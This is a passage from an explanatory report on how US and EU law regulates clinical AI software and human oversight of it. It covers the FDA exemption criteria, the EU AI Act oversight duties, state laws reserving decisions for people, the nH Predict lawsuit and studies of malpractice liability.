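| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours from the same information | Urgency |
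| Suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals | Input and finality |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same but also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
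| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Urgency and input |

The cardiovascular pair is the clearest because the two programs have the same inputs and differ only in how far ahead they predict. A doctor who sees a high long-term risk has time to ask how the software arrived at it, but may not if the risk is for the next 24 hours. The FDA does not say where between 24 hours and 90 days a prediction stops being urgent. It also classes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as a device that supports urgent decisions, without giving a time limit.

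In the FDA's pair of diagnosis examples, the exempt program may name a single disease if the alternatives are highly improbable and a clinician reviews and finalizes the diagnosis. The regulated program gives a definitive diagnosis and analyzes images or signals. Analyzing images or signals would be enough on its own to make it a device. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA classes software that gives a doctor only a ranked list of possible diagnoses as a device because it analyzes an image to produce the list.

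Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is always a device, so advice that is exempt when shown to a doctor could be regulated when shown to a patient.

The FDA presents the first and last examples in the table as ones that "provide only one recommendation", but both produce risk estimates. The software does not compare the benefit of any treatment with its harm, so it gives no advice. The FDA's condition for leniency, that only one option is appropriate, also fits a risk estimate badly because a percentage is not a treatment option.

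As a result, the FDA may regulate a prediction and leave a recommendation alone. Software that showed an emergency physician a 12% risk of a lung clot would probably count as a medical device, because she has to decide quickly. Software that drafts a treatment plan, including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment can avoid enforcement, because the FDA reasons that a clinician has time to check the plan. Regulating the prediction more strictly is sensible if the clinician does check the plan.

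### Does anyone review the basis?

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, how it works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected information about the patient. In the FDA's examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs can be exempt because it provides the full reports of the studies it relied on and identifies those that best match the patient. A program that ranks treatments for depression is a device because it does neither.

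The criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can meet it by supplying the study reports, even if no doctor ever opens them. The FDA says that "in some cases" developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to show that clinicians notice wrong recommendations. An experiment with planted errors could measure how often clinicians notice them before a product goes on sale. The evidence so far, such as the CORA study of citations, gives little reason to assume that they would.

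The FDA warns that people rely more on automated suggestions (automation bias) when they have to act fast, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. Its guidance lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device. In January 2026 the agency removed most of the language that made urgent software fail the third criterion as well, but this changes little because software that fails any one criterion is still a device.

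A doctor with a full afternoon of 15-minute appointments may not have time to read several trial reports for each patient, even when there is no emergency. Her review can also fail because the recommended descriptions leave out what she most needs to know. The FDA recommends that developers describe the patients in their data by disease, sex, ethnicity and place, but its list does not include the treatment those patients received, which was the fact missing from the pneumonia model.

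The exemption therefore depends most on the clinician's review when the FDA has not checked the software. A hospital that buys exempt software would need to test it on its own patients and check whether its staff catch the software's errors.

### What regulators and billing codes mean by "autonomous"

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, published a scheme with more levels in 2014. It classes software by how much its information matters to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Software can inform care by setting out options, drive it by guiding the next test or treatment, or diagnose or treat the patient. The two factors together place software in one of four categories, from I (lowest impact on patients) to IV (highest).

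| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

A sepsis alert would probably be in category III, because it identifies early signs of a critical illness and prompts staff to act. The scheme is better than the FDA's exemption in one respect, because a product can move up a category instead of being either inside or outside the rules. But the category depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose. If a company describes its score as information but busy staff treat everyone it flags, the software drives care in practice.

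The FDA's guidance still refers developers to this scheme and lists a related document, on the clinical evaluation of medical software, among the agency's existing policies. The FDA withdrew that document on January 7, 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

The AMA classifies software differently in the code set that US doctors use for billing. Assistive software detects something and leaves the analysis to the physician. Augmentative software analyzes or measures the data, and the physician still interprets the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician involved at the time.

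The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician must act to carry it out. At level II, it starts the process but gives the physician an opportunity to override it. At level III, it starts managing the patient's care, and the physician must step in to stop it.

"Autonomous" therefore has a broader meaning in billing than in discussions of oversight. When Doctronic's software recommends a renewal and a physician must approve it, the software has reached its conclusion alone, which resembles level I, but on Liu and Liu's scale it is at A2, with a human in the loop. The billing categories describe how much of the physician's work remains, because the codes exist to pay for that work. A hospital that sees "autonomous" on a billing form still has to check whether the software's output can affect the patient before a person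 approves it.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Taylor Wessing explains that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent conformity assessment, which most AI medical devices do. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, usually the software's maker, and the deployer, such as a hospital.

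Under the current text of Article 14, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for unexpected behavior, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

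Article 26 requires a hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who is afraid to overrule the software would not have real authority. The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. The experiments on reviewers support these duties more than they support relying on awareness of automation bias, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial.

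Neither article requires a person to approve each result. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so supervision after the fact could be enough for some products. For remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera with a database, the Act normally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

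These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. They will apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from August 2, 2028, a year later than first planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so some hospital software may face the earlier date.

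The European Commission could also reduce makers' duties before they apply. By August 2027 it must specify where device law already provides equal protection, so that makers can skip parts of the AI Act. It may limit Article 14 in this way but not Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duties in either case.

A separate reform of medical device law may go further. In December 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Act should apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal when it voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks,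 but the concern about oversight is reasonable. If lawmakers move medical devices to the part of the Act for products under separate rules, Articles 14 and 26 will no longer apply to them directly. Device law would then need its own requirements for people who supervise the software.

### State laws that reserve decisions for people

Some US states bar software from making certain decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to review requests for care. The software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so. The software must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely only on group data.

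The law does not require a person to approve a request that the software would grant. Reserving the human decision for denials is sensible because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money.

Texas regulates the clinician instead. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a health care practitioner may use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment if she acts within her license and reviews the records the AI creates. She must also tell patients she uses it. The law makes a named professional responsible for the review, but it cannot ensure that she has the time or independent information to find an error.

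Illinois went furthest, with an August 2025 law on AI therapy. Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for tasks such as preparing notes. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

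The Illinois ban applies regardless of how well the software performs. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list, and symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the chatbot group. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, and a waiting list is a weak comparison, so the trial doesn't show that unsupervised software can replace a therapist. But it suggests that a complete ban could deprive patients of some benefit, especially those who cannot find or afford a therapist. An approach like Utah's would allow the software to be tested under supervision.

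### nH Predict and the length of a nursing home stay

A law that reserves a decision for a person is easy to satisfy on paper. In 2023, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that the insurer's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying the process sped up payment for routine claims. If the figures are right, physicians almost never made the decision themselves, even though they signed every denial.

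Families who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 allege that it similarly treated a prediction as a decision. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar people in a large database to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving hospital. The families allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary.

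One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family then spent $12,000 to $14,000 a month on his care until he died about a year later. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that physicians decide coverage under Medicare's criteria.

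Suppose nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days for a man with a broken leg, the average for similar patients. The estimate could be accurate and many of those patients would still need longer. An insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut off their care even though the software had made no error. The average also reflects how long insurers paid for care in the past, which may differ from how long patients needed it. Whether this man can safely go home depends on whether he can climb his stairs and who is there to help.

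The dispute is therefore about how staff used the predicted length of stay. STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) reported that managers had told case managers to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, or about four hours on a 17-day stay. If the report is accurate, employees had very little room for their own judgment, regardless of who signed the denial. UnitedHealth disputes this account, and none of the sources discussed here includes a court ruling on the central allegation.

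The complaint's most quoted figure, an error rate of over 90% for the tool, is weaker. It is based on patients winning about nine in ten of their appeals, but the complaint also states that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about two appeals and fewer than two reversals for every 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so their success rate is poor evidence about the other 998 denials. The low appeal rate doesn't show that those denials were right either, since many sick and elderly people may lack the strength or the help to appeal.

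In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The plaintiffs argue that the company's policy documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. Patients may therefore be protected by a promise in a contract even if no law on AI protects them.

California's SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in the state. His plan was part of Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide federal Medicare benefits, and federal rules override most state laws on such plans. In guidance issued in February 2024, the federal agency in charge of Medicare told insurers that they may use software to predict the length of a stay, but may not end coverage because of that prediction alone. They must reassess the patient's condition first.

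### The AMA's position and the case for licensing AI

The AMA published several frameworks on clinical AI in 2026. In the first, published in August, it insists that doctors remain central to patient care and that humans stay in the loop (Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In October it published a second, on agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. Its main principle, according to Bruce, is that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence. A third, published on October 29, sets out who should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures that involve AI (Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

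The August and October principles are in tension. If evidence can justify giving software authority, then some software should eventually be able to act without a human approving every case. A requirement that humans always stay in the loop would rule this out, however strong the evidence. The two are compatible only if "in the loop" includes supervision after the fact, or if the authority software can be given doesn't include acting alone.

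The AMA is firmer about the status of a physician. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". The association distinguishes between AI as a tool that supports health care and the practice of medicine, which it reserves for people. It also has a professional interest in this boundary, since its members would compete with licensed software. That interest doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it is a reason to examine them carefully.

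*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) argues for licensing clinical AI. The FDA's process suits a product with a narrow purpose, such as finding one eye disease in photographs. A language model can discuss almost any complaint, so no set of trials could cover everything it might do. States already license doctors without testing them on every disease. They require education, examinations and supervised practice, limit what some professionals may do, and can suspend a license. A licensing system for AI could similarly define its scope of practice and require regular reviews.

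The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would remove one federal obstacle to AI prescribing. It would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has cleared or approved it.

Licensing works for doctors partly because people who have the abilities an exam tests tend to have related abilities it doesn't test. This may not hold for software, since high exam scores did not predict good treatment choices in the ClinPivot study. A company can also replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little from month to month. A fault in a licensed model could affect every patient who uses it that day, not just the patients of one careless doctor.

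The threat of losing a license gives a doctor a reason to be careful, because suspension would take away her livelihood. Software has no livelihood to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the company. This is an argument for licensing the company to provide a particular service, with insurance, independent tests after each major update and a duty to report harm. The license would keep useful parts of medical licensing, such as supervised practice and a limited scope, without treating the software as a physician.

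### Malpractice when a doctor follows or rejects AI advice

An injured patient in the US can usually sue the treating doctor, whatever authority the software has. The patient has to show that the doctor failed to meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this failure caused the injury. Following the software's recommendation is not a sufficient defense by itself.

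Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, examined when doctors may be liable for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. A doctor who gives standard care is generally safe from liability, even if the software recommended something else that would have been better for the patient. A doctor who departs from standard care on the software's advice may be liable if the patient is harmed. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. It gives them little reason to follow unusual advice, even though a very accurate system could help most in those cases. This would change if courts came to regard the use of AI as part of standard care.

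Ordinary people may judge such cases differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI software's advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The software recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. Giving standard care and following the software's advice each made participants judge the doctor more favorably. Accepting a recommendation of the standard dose therefore protected her on both counts, but rejecting an unusual recommendation to give the standard dose offered no comparable protection.

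In a later experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*). The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
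| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The share of jurors who blamed the radiologist was 14 to 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI finding than when no AI was used. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was little or no lower than without AI. In the brain bleed case, the share who sided with the patient fell from 73% to 49% when jurors also learned how often the software's positive findings were false alarms.

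Both experiments used short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts, but the difference between the groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned the stories at random.

That difference could influence how doctors practice. A radiologist gets no credit for dismissing 50 false alarms and sparing 50 patients a needless scan, but if she dismisses one correct alarm, the software's record can become evidence against her. She may therefore order more tests when the software flags something, which would undo some of the benefit of having a person review its findings. In breast screening, for example, she might recall more healthy women.

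The FDA's fourth criterion adds to the doctor's exposure to liability. Software is exempt when a clinician can review the basis for its advice and rely on her own judgment, so the developer can argue that any mistake was hers. That argument is fair if she had the time and information to catch the error. It is much weaker if the software left out the fact she needed, as the pneumonia model would have done, or if her hospital gave her only a minute to approve the plan. The maker of the eye-screening software accepted liability for its diagnoses, but a doctor who uses exempt software usually has no such promise from the developer.
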